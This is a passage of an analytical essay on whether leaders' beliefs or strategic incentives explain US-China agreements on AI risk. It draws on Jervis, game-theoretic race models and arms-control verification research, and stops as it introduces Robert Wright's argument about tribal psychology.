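# Leaders' psychology and strategic incentives in agreements on AI risk between the United States and China

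## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

The United States and China lead in building advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and their governments negotiate over its dangers while competing to build it faster. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to open a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). But Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

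Observers disagree about what prevents a stronger agreement. Some point to leaders' beliefs about how dangerous AI is and their perceptions of the rival. Others point to incentives and institutions that would influence anyone in office. If leaders' beliefs are the obstacle, briefings and personal contact could open the way to an agreement. If incentives are the obstacle, the effort should go into better monitoring and changing what each side stands to gain from racing.

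### Terms, and four grades of agreement

Arms control is when states that might fight each other agree to limit the weapons they build, test, deploy or use. Verification is how each side checks that the other keeps its word, for instance with satellite photographs, seismometers that detect underground explosions, or factory inspections. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers keep changing.

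In most writing on AI risk, superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Trump, however, prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and The Korea Times reports that the two presidents agreed to adopt the term. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" they set up therefore covers AI in general, and its name is not evidence that the two governments share a fear of machines beyond human control.

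The word "agreement" covers commitments that range from weak to strong. Talks are the weakest, since officials only meet and exchange views. A shared statement goes further because both governments endorse the same text, though often neither can check whether the other honours it. A crisis channel gives officials a standing way to reach each other when something goes wrong, and it requires people to staff it and answer. Binding limits with monitoring are the strongest, because each side gives up something it could otherwise build or do and lets the other check that it has complied.

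An explanation that works for one grade of agreement may fail for another. Rivals with strong incentives to keep racing can still want a hotline, because an accident would hurt both. The United States and the Soviet Union opened theirs in 1963 and kept building missiles. A summit that produces a crisis channel is therefore weak evidence against the claim that incentives rule out limits. A leader's change of heart may still have mattered if it brought about the talks, even if they produced no limits.

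### What each explanation claims

The psychological explanation is that agreement depends on what particular leaders believe, fear and perceive, and on whether that changes. The American writer Robert Wright takes this side in the debate about AI. If the explanation is right, a leader with different beliefs in the same office in the same year should produce a different result. The explanation is wrong if leaders who disagree sharply about the danger or about the rival keep accepting and refusing the same terms. It is also doubtful if a leader's change of mind has no effect.

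According to the structural explanation, agreement depends on circumstances any leader would face: relative power, payoffs, monitoring, domestic politics and institutions. If this is right, agreement should follow when those circumstances change, and deadlock should persist when they do not. A treaty reached while they stay the same is evidence against the explanation, and so is a new leader abandoning a treaty when nothing else has changed.

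Scholars have long divided along this line. In *Investigating Leaders*, Breuning (2022) contrasts theories of the international system, which assume that states react in similar ways to the same incentives, with foreign policy analysis, which studies how leaders define the situation they face. Foreign policy analysts therefore need evidence of what a leader thought the situation was, whereas a theorist of the international system can work out the rational response from the incentives alone.

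### Why they are hard to separate

Trump's reason for refusing to slow down shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart. "We're leading by a lot", he said in remarks reported by CBS News, putting the lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and adding that some people said two. This reason sounds structural because a lead is a matter of relative power, but incentives act through what leaders believe. Trump acted on an estimate, which he gave as a range, and another president with other advisers might have put it lower.

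Circumstances also shape leaders' beliefs. Crises frighten people, and intelligence agencies decide what information leaders see. Circumstances help select leaders as well. A country that feels threatened may promote politicians who already distrust the rival, and their distrust then looks like the cause of a policy that the threat would have produced anyway.

Leaders in turn change their circumstances. *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (Byman and Pollack 2001) gives the example of Kaiser Wilhelm II's battle fleet. After the Kaiser decided to build it, a coalition of German industrialists and naval officers formed and made it hard for Berlin to back out of its naval rivalry with Britain. A historian who began with the coalition would attribute this difficulty to domestic politics and overlook the Kaiser's earlier decision.

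Leaders' professed beliefs are also unreliable evidence. In *Psychology and Security*, the political scientist Robert Jervis warned that such beliefs are often rationalisations, sometimes without the leader being aware of it. Members of the George W. Bush administration felt strongly threatened by Iraq in 2002 and early 2003, and in Jervis's account they came to believe that the occupation would be short and cheap because they already favoured invading. A leader who announces a new fear of AI on the day of signing an agreement may similarly be rationalising a decision already made.

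Jervis also distinguished two sources of hostility that look alike from outside. Two states' interests may really conflict, or the hostility may be at least partly self-fulfilling because each side's attempts to make itself safe alarm the other. Correcting a misperception can help in the second case but may do nothing in the first. Japan in the 1930s didn't fit neatly into either. Its leaders sought control of raw materials in Asia for security, because they expected a war with the West, yet Jervis found it hard to think of any reassurance that would have satisfied them. Better understanding between leaders would therefore have done little to reduce the hostility.

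### Jervis's problem

Jervis (2013), in *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?*, argues that a leader matters, in the sense relevant here, only if another plausible leader in the same position would have acted differently. Showing that a president made a decision, agonised over it and took the credit is not enough, because a rival might also have agonised and made the same decision.

Historians cannot rerun a year with a different leader in office, so they rely on two weaker methods. They can compare a leader with a predecessor or successor, but circumstances change between the two. They can also imagine a different leader in the same year, which holds circumstances fixed, but then they have to supply that leader's choices and tend to draw them from the theory they are testing. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, former students of Jervis who contributed to the roundtable that opens with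 Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, report that he saw limits in even well-structured versions of both methods. After reviewing the American presidents since the Cold War, he concluded that one cannot clearly infer that differences between them explain much of the course of American foreign policy. His conclusion carries some weight because he had built his career on the importance of leaders' perceptions. But it concerns only what the evidence can show, and the differences may have been large but hard to detect.

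Jervis's *Psychology and Security* gives an example from arms control. When Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger took office in 1969, they worried that the plans they inherited from Lyndon Johnson could lead to an agreement that banned missile defences without restraining the weapons that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. They then followed much of Johnson's path and accepted such an agreement. The change of president and of stated beliefs made less difference than we would expect from the psychological explanation.

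A "plausible" substitute should be someone who could really have held the office, such as the defeated candidate, the deputy or the main rival inside the party. If anyone at all counted, every leader would matter, because a pacifist or a madman would always have done something else, while counting only people who share the leader's views would mean that no leader mattered.

Even then, informed people disagree. The best-known modern case is the American presidential election of 2000, in which Bush narrowly beat Al Gore. As one contributor to *Ideology Realpolitik and US Foreign Policy* sets out the logic, if the preferences of Bush's circle were necessary for the Iraq war, a Gore presidency would have been enough to prevent it. The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* judges that Gore would probably have fought in Afghanistan but not in Iraq. The political scientist Frank Harvey devoted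 a book to the same question and concluded that path dependence and momentum explain the war much better than Bush's leadership does. If informed people disagree about a well-documented decision in an open society, judgements about what a different Soviet or Chinese leader would have done deserve even less confidence.

### The case for studying individuals

Byman and Pollack defend the study of leaders against colleagues who, they believe, had left leaders out of explanations of international politics. Their article opens with an episode that fits Jervis's test about as well as any historical case can. In January 1762, Prussia was near collapse after years of war against Austria, France and Russia when the Russian empress Elizabeth died. Her successor, Peter III, idolised the Prussian king, Frederick the Great. He promptly made peace and ordered the Russian armies home, although the balance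 of forces was the same as in the last weeks of Elizabeth's life.

Byman and Pollack argue mainly against the theorist Kenneth Waltz, who sorted explanations of war into three "images": the behaviour of individuals, the internal organisation of states, and the position of states in a system with no government above them. Waltz favoured the third. Byman and Pollack answer three objections from him and his followers.

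Waltz's first argument was that human nature cannot explain war, because human nature is constant while war comes and goes. One reply is that this argument ignores the differences between individuals. Personalities vary widely, and that variation might explain why some states fight while others in similar positions do not.

Another objection is that a theory that accounted for every leader's character would have too many variables to be useful. Byman and Pollack value accuracy over simplicity. They say a model with hundreds of variables that took a month to run but predicted perfectly would be better than a simple one that captured occasional tendencies.

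The remaining objection, which bears most directly on agreements, is that a particular leader's intentions hardly matter if every state puts its own security first and can never be sure of the others. They cite Stephen Walt's research on alliances in response, which found that the distribution of power alone predicted poorly who sided with whom. They add that states content with the existing order can sometimes convince rivals that they are content, and can then keep their defence budgets low. If such reassurance is possible, the explanation should include a leader's intentions and the rival's reading of them.

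These replies show that leaders can matter, but the psychological explanation needs more than that. Byman and Pollack acknowledge that they picked easy cases, including Hitler, Napoleon and Saddam Hussein, to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Their cases deal chiefly with war, conquest and alliances, and none centers on a mutual limit on weapons. Waltz's third image is also narrower than the structural explanation as defined here, which includes domestic politics and institutions. Even if relative power does not explain an agreement, those other structural factors might, rather than a leader's beliefs.

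Byman and Pollack expect a leader's personality to have more influence where power is concentrated in one person's hands, where outside and domestic pressures conflict or are ambiguous, and where circumstances are fluid. The first condition suggests that personality may not have the same influence in Beijing as in Washington. In 2001 they used China as an example, asking whether Jiang Zemin had as much influence over policy as Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping had.

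The claim about fluid times seems to conflict with the political scientist Stephen Benedict Dyson's view that leaders matter most in situations between routine business and emergencies, when several courses look reasonable. He borrows a phrase from Jervis to explain that when the "room is on fire", everyone runs for the door, so character makes as little difference as it does in routine business. The two positions are compatible if a leader's influence depends on how many reasonable options a crisis leaves open. Some emergencies leave only one, but others leave several, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and Dyson suggests wondering how Nixon would have handled it if he had narrowly won the 1960 election.

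### Three questions for every case

Because beliefs and circumstances are entangled, it is worth establishing which came first. Jervis's problem also provides a way to test how much the leader mattered. Both approaches depend on reading minds or imagining alternatives, so it helps to ask a third question, for which the evidence is in the text of the agreement.

| Question | Answer if the psychological explanation is right | Answer if the structural explanation is right |
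|---|---|---|
| Which changed first, beliefs or circumstances? | A leader's view of the danger or of the rival changed, and agreement followed while power, monitoring and domestic politics stayed much as they were | Power, monitoring or domestic politics changed first; beliefs caught up later or never changed |
| Would another plausible leader have done the same? | No | Yes, though perhaps somewhat earlier or later |
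| What do the agreement's terms reflect? | What the leaders most feared, and how far they trusted each other | What each side could monitor, could afford to give up and could win approval for at home |

Private records from before the decision are better evidence of timing than speeches made after it, because leaders can rationalise a decision once they have made it, as Jervis argued. A crisis can change beliefs and circumstances in the same week, and then the order of events does little to show which one led to the decision. Whether people who lived through the same crisis drew different lessons from it is more informative.

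Analysts have to ask separately about the United States and China whether another leader would have made the same choice. Because an agreement needs both governments' consent, a single unusual leader can block a deal that most others would have signed, but can seldom make one alone. Where the two governments reached no agreement, analysts have to examine the proposals and the points on which talks broke down instead of final terms.

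The answers need not all favour the same explanation. A leader may decide whether and when to negotiate, while circumstances determine what the two countries can sign. The balance between the two may also vary by grade, since a president can agree to talks in an afternoon, whereas monitored limits need inspectors, cooperative agencies and, for an American treaty, two-thirds of the Senate. That would confine leaders' influence mostly to the lower grades but would not make it trivial. The Strategist argues that small early choices can produce large divergences later. For example, one leader may open a dialogue in which another negotiates a limit years afterwards.

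## What incentives predict: racing, restraint and monitoring

Analysts can state the structural explanation precisely using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They write down what each government gains or loses from every combination of choices, then look for combinations in which neither government could do better by changing only its own choice.

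### One race, with numbers

Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, since both spend heavily and neither ends up ahead. If either side races, there is also a chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. A leader's estimate of that chance is the danger estimate, p. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

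| One side's expected payoff | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 − 10p |
| Race | 5 − 10p | 1 − 10p |

If the rival races, racing is always better by 1, because the danger exists either way. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when 5 − 10p is more than 3, which means that p, the leader's estimate of the danger, is below 0.2. A leader with an estimate that low does better by racing whatever the rival does. When this is true of both leaders, they are in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, because both would still prefer joint restraint to a race. At p = 0.1, both sides race and each expects 0, when restraint would have given each of them 3.

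Once p passes 0.2, a side does better by matching a rival's restraint than by racing, and the situation becomes an assurance game. Each side prefers restraint only if it is confident enough that the other will also hold back. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, because neither side gains by switching alone.

How much confidence in the rival a leader needs before holding back depends on p. A leader estimates the probability, r, that the rival will hold back if the leader's own side does. Because neither side sees the other's decision in time to react, r is the same whichever choice the leader makes. At p = 0.3, holding back is worth 3 if the rival holds back and −3 if it races, while racing is worth 2 or −2. The average values are 6r − 3 for holding back and 4r − 2 for racing, so a side should hold back only if r exceeds 0.5. In general, r has to exceed 1/(10p − 1). This threshold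 is two-thirds at p = 0.25 and one-quarter at p = 0.5, so a more frightened leader needs less confidence in the rival.

These thresholds complicate the search for evidence about leaders. A president whose estimate of the danger rose from 2% to 15% would have changed his mind a great deal but would still race, while a further rise to 25% could reverse the policy. If a leader grows more worried and policy doesn't change, the worry may not have reached the threshold.

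Both countries can end up racing even when one leader is frightened enough to stop. Suppose the American president puts p at 0.3 and the Chinese leader puts it at 0.1. The Chinese leader expects 4 from racing alone and 3 from joint restraint, and would also race if the United States did. An American president who knows this puts r at zero and races too, expecting −2 from racing rather than −3 from restraint.

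Monitoring could still get the unconvinced leader to agree to restraint. At p = 0.1, joint racing is worth 0 to that leader, who therefore prefers joint restraint if racing alone is impossible. Suppose the other side would detect a secret race with probability d and immediately start racing too. Cheating is then worth 4 if undetected and 0 if detected, and it stops being worthwhile once d exceeds 0.25. Even fairly poor monitoring would therefore be enough, without the Chinese leader becoming any more afraid of AI. In the structural explanation, much depends on whether the two sides can monitor each other on terms they will accept.

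### The case for racing and the replies

The formal literature on AI races goes back to a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In their model, teams choose how many safety precautions to take, and precautions slow them down. The likelihood of disaster depends on the teams' capabilities, the enmity between them and what each knows about the others' progress. Openness can make catastrophe more likely in this model because, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains, knowing too much about a rival's progress can tempt a team to skimp on safety.

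Later models have nearly the same structure as the worked game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study two countries that can either develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate and neglect safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to build it gets a payoff of A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either of them accelerated. If only one accelerates, the cautious country has a chance x of coming first, which is less than 0.5. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, and in an assurance game, which the three researchers call a coordination game,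 if it is smaller.

They also model a race with many rounds, any of which may produce AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain in this model if the countries expect AGI to take a long time and if cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. Believing that AGI is imminent makes restraint harder, even when nobody's view of the danger has changed. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate over time to a race model and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

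Roussel and colleagues use a similar model, but they fix the chance of disaster from racing at 15% and vary how bad the disaster is compared with the value of winning safely. In their model, two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt about the technology, both race if the disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those thresholds, they play an assurance game.

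The worked game treats the two sides as identical, but their model also allows one country to be ahead. A country with a comfortable lead may prefer to pause, since it would probably still win and has more to fear from disaster than from its rival. The country behind may race anyway, because cutting corners on safety is its only chance to overtake. In September 2026, however, Trump gave the American lead as a reason not to slow down. In the model, a leader who does that must either think a disaster would be mild or believe the lead is less secure than he says.

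The best-known argument against a treaty came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argued that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought that any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see how much it could gain by being first. A lead of a few months might decide the outcome permanently, and "breakout", a sudden dash for superintelligence by one party to an agreement, would be too easy. He concluded that an arms control agreement would be extremely unstable.

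In the worked game, this means that the prize for racing alone is much more than 5. If it were 13 or more, restraint would not be the better choice at any estimate of the danger, even if the rival were certain to hold back. But the result also depends on the size of the loss. With a prize of 13 and a loss of 100, the threshold falls to p = 0.1. Aschenbrenner's conclusion therefore depends on his judgement that the advantage is enormous and the expected loss from disaster is smaller. Someone who thought superintelligence was uncontrollable could accept everything he wrote about breakout and still expect both governments to want a treaty.

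In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against him from his own premises. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. An American project that threatened to neutralise China's nuclear deterrent would then give Beijing a reason to attack data centres before the project was finished. Secrecy would not prevent this, because the project would be too large to hide. If spies could steal its results, China would keep pace. The premise of a decisive advantage also makes loss of control more likely, because only a very sudden jump in capability would leave rivals no time to catch up, and such a jump would also leave the least time to develop methods of control. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would gain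 overwhelming power at home.

Katzke and Futerman infer from these dangers that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A side with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The worked game gives the same threshold only when p is 1, meaning that disaster is certain. Katzke and Futerman say their reasoning would still hold if the preference for restraint were much weaker. That is correct, but each side would then need more confidence in its rival and better monitoring.

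They also describe a case in which a rational state races. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, they should build it. The argument against racing therefore depends on how bad leaders think defeat would be compared with catastrophe, and how likely they think each is. It is also weaker for a leader who expects AI to bring a gradual advantage across the economy, because that leader does not accept the premise that makes the race so dangerous.

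Deterrence is another way to reduce the reward for racing alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. If the threat worked, a country that raced alone could no longer expect the payoff of 5. Neither side would have to trust the other, but each would need to detect the other's project in time to stop it.

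Karl Mueller examines attacks of this kind in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Small or covert attacks are hard to attribute and therefore hard to deter, though they may also achieve less. A government might reassure a rival by leaving its own facilities exposed, but the US government could not easily do this because the American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private firms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. A campaign of sabotage would be unlikely to reduce that risk.

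Some analysts doubt that AGI would give a decisive advantage. In the same volume as Mueller, James Fearon argues that AGI would not enable a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists similar reasons for doubt: states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still invite retaliation. If these analysts are right, racing alone is worth less than Aschenbrenner supposed. Leaders in Washington and Beijing would then have less reason to race or to sabotage each other's efforts, provided they share this view.

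The most ambitious proposal for joint restraint is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that regards human extinction as a likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training any new AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would approve and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some systems had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

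The MIRI researchers consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. In the worked game, a leader facing that probability (p = 0.1) would race, so the researchers are in effect assigning the disaster a loss far greater than 10. With a loss of 30, the threshold would be about 7%. They acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead and might leak sensitive information, and that the political will for it did not exist. Their text is useful here mainly because it details what each side would have to reveal under a strict limit.

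### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for the scarcity of arms control agreements, is incomplete. A state that wants to prove its good faith can let the other side inspect, and with enough access the other side would catch any violation at once. Neither trust nor friendly intentions would then be necessary. They ask why states so seldom allow that much access when arms races cost both sides so much.

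They answer with a model in which one state can arm and another can respond by attacking, arming in turn or taking some other costly action. In each round the second state offers a settlement of their disputes, and the first decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest secretly in weapons. Each investment succeeds with some probability. Monitoring may miss a violation but never produces a false alarm, and it costs nothing to run. Both states know all the payoffs. The model's distinctive assumption is that monitoring can also reveal other military information, which would help the monitoring state in a war between the two.

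Without a deal, the first state arms, and the second may then respond. A deal saves the cost of all this, and the second state can use the savings to reward compliance. In Coe and Vaynman's notation, slightly simplified, the first state resists the temptation to cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A round of secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success brings a gain of G compared with what the cheat would get under punishment. The left side is the penalty. S is the reward that the cheat forfeits, and the bracket is the probability that the other side finds out, either because monitoring detects the effort, with probability τ, or because the new weapons appear. The factor δ is the weight that states give to the future. Better monitoring raises the left side, while weapons that a state can build quickly, or that would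 greatly change the balance of power, raise the right.

This inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring. If satellites, spies and newspapers already provide it, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If not, the first state has to allow more monitoring, and there is also a maximum, beyond which the other state would learn so much that it would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict between showing compliance and protecting secrets the transparency-security trade-off. Suppose that the agreement needs a 70% chance of detecting a violation. If the first state can safely allow monitoring that achieves 80%, a deal is possible. If it can safely allow only 50%, no level of access satisfies both sides.

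In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's claim that breakout is too easy. Easy breakout raises the standard that monitoring has to meet, but the damage that such monitoring does to the inspected state is what makes an agreement impossible.

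Iraq is their most striking case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, yet his government continued to obstruct inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Access that could have proved his innocence would also have helped his enemies to remove him. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow in those years, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. His government mainly obstructed access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

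Perceptions mattered in this case too. Senior American officials mostly took Iraq's refusals as a sign of guilt and did not see how much danger the inspections posed to Saddam. According to Coe and Vaynman's theory, understanding his motives better would not have produced a deal on inspections, because the danger was real. That understanding might still have weakened the argument for war.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties but never agreed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in the open, so spies and the press could count them, and the treaties contained no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription let France expand its forces quickly in an emergency. France would not accept limits on armies or air forces without inspections. Britain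 refused inspections because they would have exposed how low its military stocks had fallen, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Since the same governments, with much the same leaders, negotiated on all these forces, the different outcomes are easier to explain by what they could monitor than by their beliefs about war.

Coe and Vaynman report similar patterns in the Cold War. The arms races they examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows how much was at stake but does not mean that the trade-off caused all that spending. They also chose their cases for variety, not at random. They argue that hawks can block treaties only because the trade-off prevents monitoring strict enough to satisfy them. This is open to dispute, because a hawk who opposes any agreement can always ask for more access than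 the rival will give.

### Which technologies states can limit

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later asked why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They separated two properties that the phrase "dual use" combines. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Monitors have to look more closely when it is low. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology is highly integrated, monitors who come to inspect one thing also see many others.

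To test this, they classified 24 weapons technologies from the modern era. Some changed category as they developed, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few other uses | Woven into the economy or the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970. States reached agreements with few problems of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States often agreed but relied on their own intelligence or kept inspections narrow. |
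| Hard to tell military from civilian | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements succeeded with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, recent drones and modern biotechnology. Agreements almost always failed. |

The one exception in the last group, the Biological Weapons Convention, had no verification system, and the Soviet Union violated it. Nuclear technology shows why the two properties should be considered separately. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments let them in partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

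The history of rockets suggests that a technology's position in the table can change. In 1964, when Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ballistic missile freeze. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos and looked quite different from space launchers, and the two countries could limit them without inspections. Better satellites also helped, and it is hard to say how much each change contributed. Other weaknesses of the table are that its best category contains only two cases and that Vaynman and Volpe themselves judged both the properties of each technology and why talks succeeded or failed.

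They expect AI to fall into the worst category, which they call the "dead zone", because military and civilian systems can run on the same algorithms and AI is spreading through armies and economies. Their chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues therefore proposes an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. This might help with autonomous weapons, but it would do less about superintelligence, which could come from a commercial laboratory with no military label.

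Katzke and Futerman accept that conclusion about AI in general but think that superintelligence projects are an exception. They argue that such a project would need the largest data centres, which are easy to tell apart from ordinary civilian computing, and that no economy could depend on a system that did not yet exist. The second point is sound, but the first depends on how companies build AI. They concede that it would be weaker if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train powerful systems with much less computation. A company may also use the same cluster to train its next model and to serve its customers, in which case an inspector looking for training would see the cluster serving customers.

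### Checking the computers

Training compute, the computation used to create a model, is the part of AI development that monitors can observe most easily. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) works through a modest agreement based on training compute. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size and let a joint body monitor it. The purpose would be to prevent surprises, and neither country would have to stop training. Even this agreement requires some common interest. If a large lead in AI brought lasting dominance, the leading country would gain nothing by warning its rival.

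Daley argues that the familiar problems of verification make one another worse in AI. A government that fears espionage restricts the data it hands over, which leaves the other government less certain about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof, as opponents of a nuclear test ban did in the dispute over inspections. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which renews the fear of espionage. AI speeds up the cycle, because software that is better at spotting violations is also better at extracting secrets from harmless-looking records. A history of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how fast a country could mobilise its computers. The inspected government also has to worry about what future AI systems will infer from the data it hands over today.

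This feedback loop is a forecast, since no such agreement exists to test it. It also adds an effect missing from Coe and Vaynman's model, in which better monitoring by satellites and spies always makes a deal easier. If Daley is right, better analysis can make a deal harder, because the inspected side can safely allow less access.

Recent research on verification suggests that buildings and chips are the most promising things to monitor. A frontier training cluster needs thousands of specialised chips, a large power supply and cooling, and a few firms dominate its supply chain. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments could track new chips from the factory and find most existing ones by combining sales records, intelligence, power consumption data, surprise inspections and whistleblower reports. Small sites would be much harder to find. Their draft agreement would bar anyone from keeping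 more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in a single rack, which is too small to detect by satellite.

Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. Monitors would first need to distinguish training new models from running existing ones. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access at first, then replacing some inspectors with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which the coalition would still have to develop. Cryptographic methods are the least intrusive option but also the least proven. They could in principle let a chip's owner prove how much computation a run used without disclosing the details. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the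 protection would hold across a whole agreement against a hostile state's intelligence service.

Compute is also an imperfect sign of capability. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computation, so a limit that is strict today may permit dangerous systems in a few years. Models can also gain abilities without further training by using more computation to answer a question. Scher and colleagues would ban some research into algorithms. That would close a gap in the treaty, but researchers carry ideas in their heads and need few chips to work on them. Enforcement would therefore mean monitoring people and laboratories, which would make the trade-off more severe where the compute limit is weakest.

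Monitors also need to detect a forbidden run before the model has been trained and copied, because after that it is too late to prevent the violation. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity and penalties agreed in advance. He also recommends that scientists from both countries start testing monitoring methods together before their governments take fixed positions. A similar group of seismologists laid the technical groundwork for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, but the work took two decades.

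For now, the two governments could probably watch each other's largest data centres without much cooperation, which may be enough for an agreement to give warning of very large training runs. A strict limit on capability would need far more access, and neither the technology nor the institutions to make that access safe are ready. This supports the structural explanation for the strongest agreements, but has little bearing on talks, shared statements or crisis channels, which require hardly any monitoring.

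### Where p and r come from

The worked game takes p and r as given, and the published models simplify beliefs in similar ways. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same view of the risks and rewards. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of losing control as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs about it to future work. They cite signs that concern has grown, such as open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024, but alarm among experts and voters does not measure what an American president or a Chinese leader believes.

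The choice between racing and restraint can depend on those beliefs alone. With every payoff in the table unchanged, a rise in p from 0.15 to 0.25 turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. At p = 0.3, a rise in r from 0.4 to 0.6 makes restraint the better choice. Two leaders who had read the same intelligence reports could hold beliefs on opposite sides of either threshold, and the payoffs don't determine which side a particular leader will be on.

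## How leaders' beliefs and biases could decide the outcome

Robert Wright's book *The God Test* (2026) offers an account of where such beliefs come from and why they go wrong. His earlier books deal with evolutionary psychology and the history of cooperation. *The God We Deserve*, an interview about the book on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, summarises his view that psychology is the main constraint on governing AI.

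### Wright's argument

Wright begins with dangers that cross borders. AI can help someone in any country make a bioweapon or break into the computers that run another country's infrastructure. A government therefore can't keep its people safe by controlling only what happens on its own territory, as Wright told the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright 2026). It also has to know that nobody abroad is building certain kinds of AI. States will have to coordinate, and Wright would start with the United States and China because they lead the field.

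Wright thinks the two governments have trouble seeing this shared interest because of a set of biases he calls the psychology of tribalism. He stresses attribution error most, which means explaining a rival's hostile acts by its character and one's own by circumstances. When the rival does something good, people call it a temporary pose. Wright told the law professor Jack Goldsmith, in an interview also called *The God Test*, that once people regard a foreign leader as an enemy, that leader can do little to change their minds.

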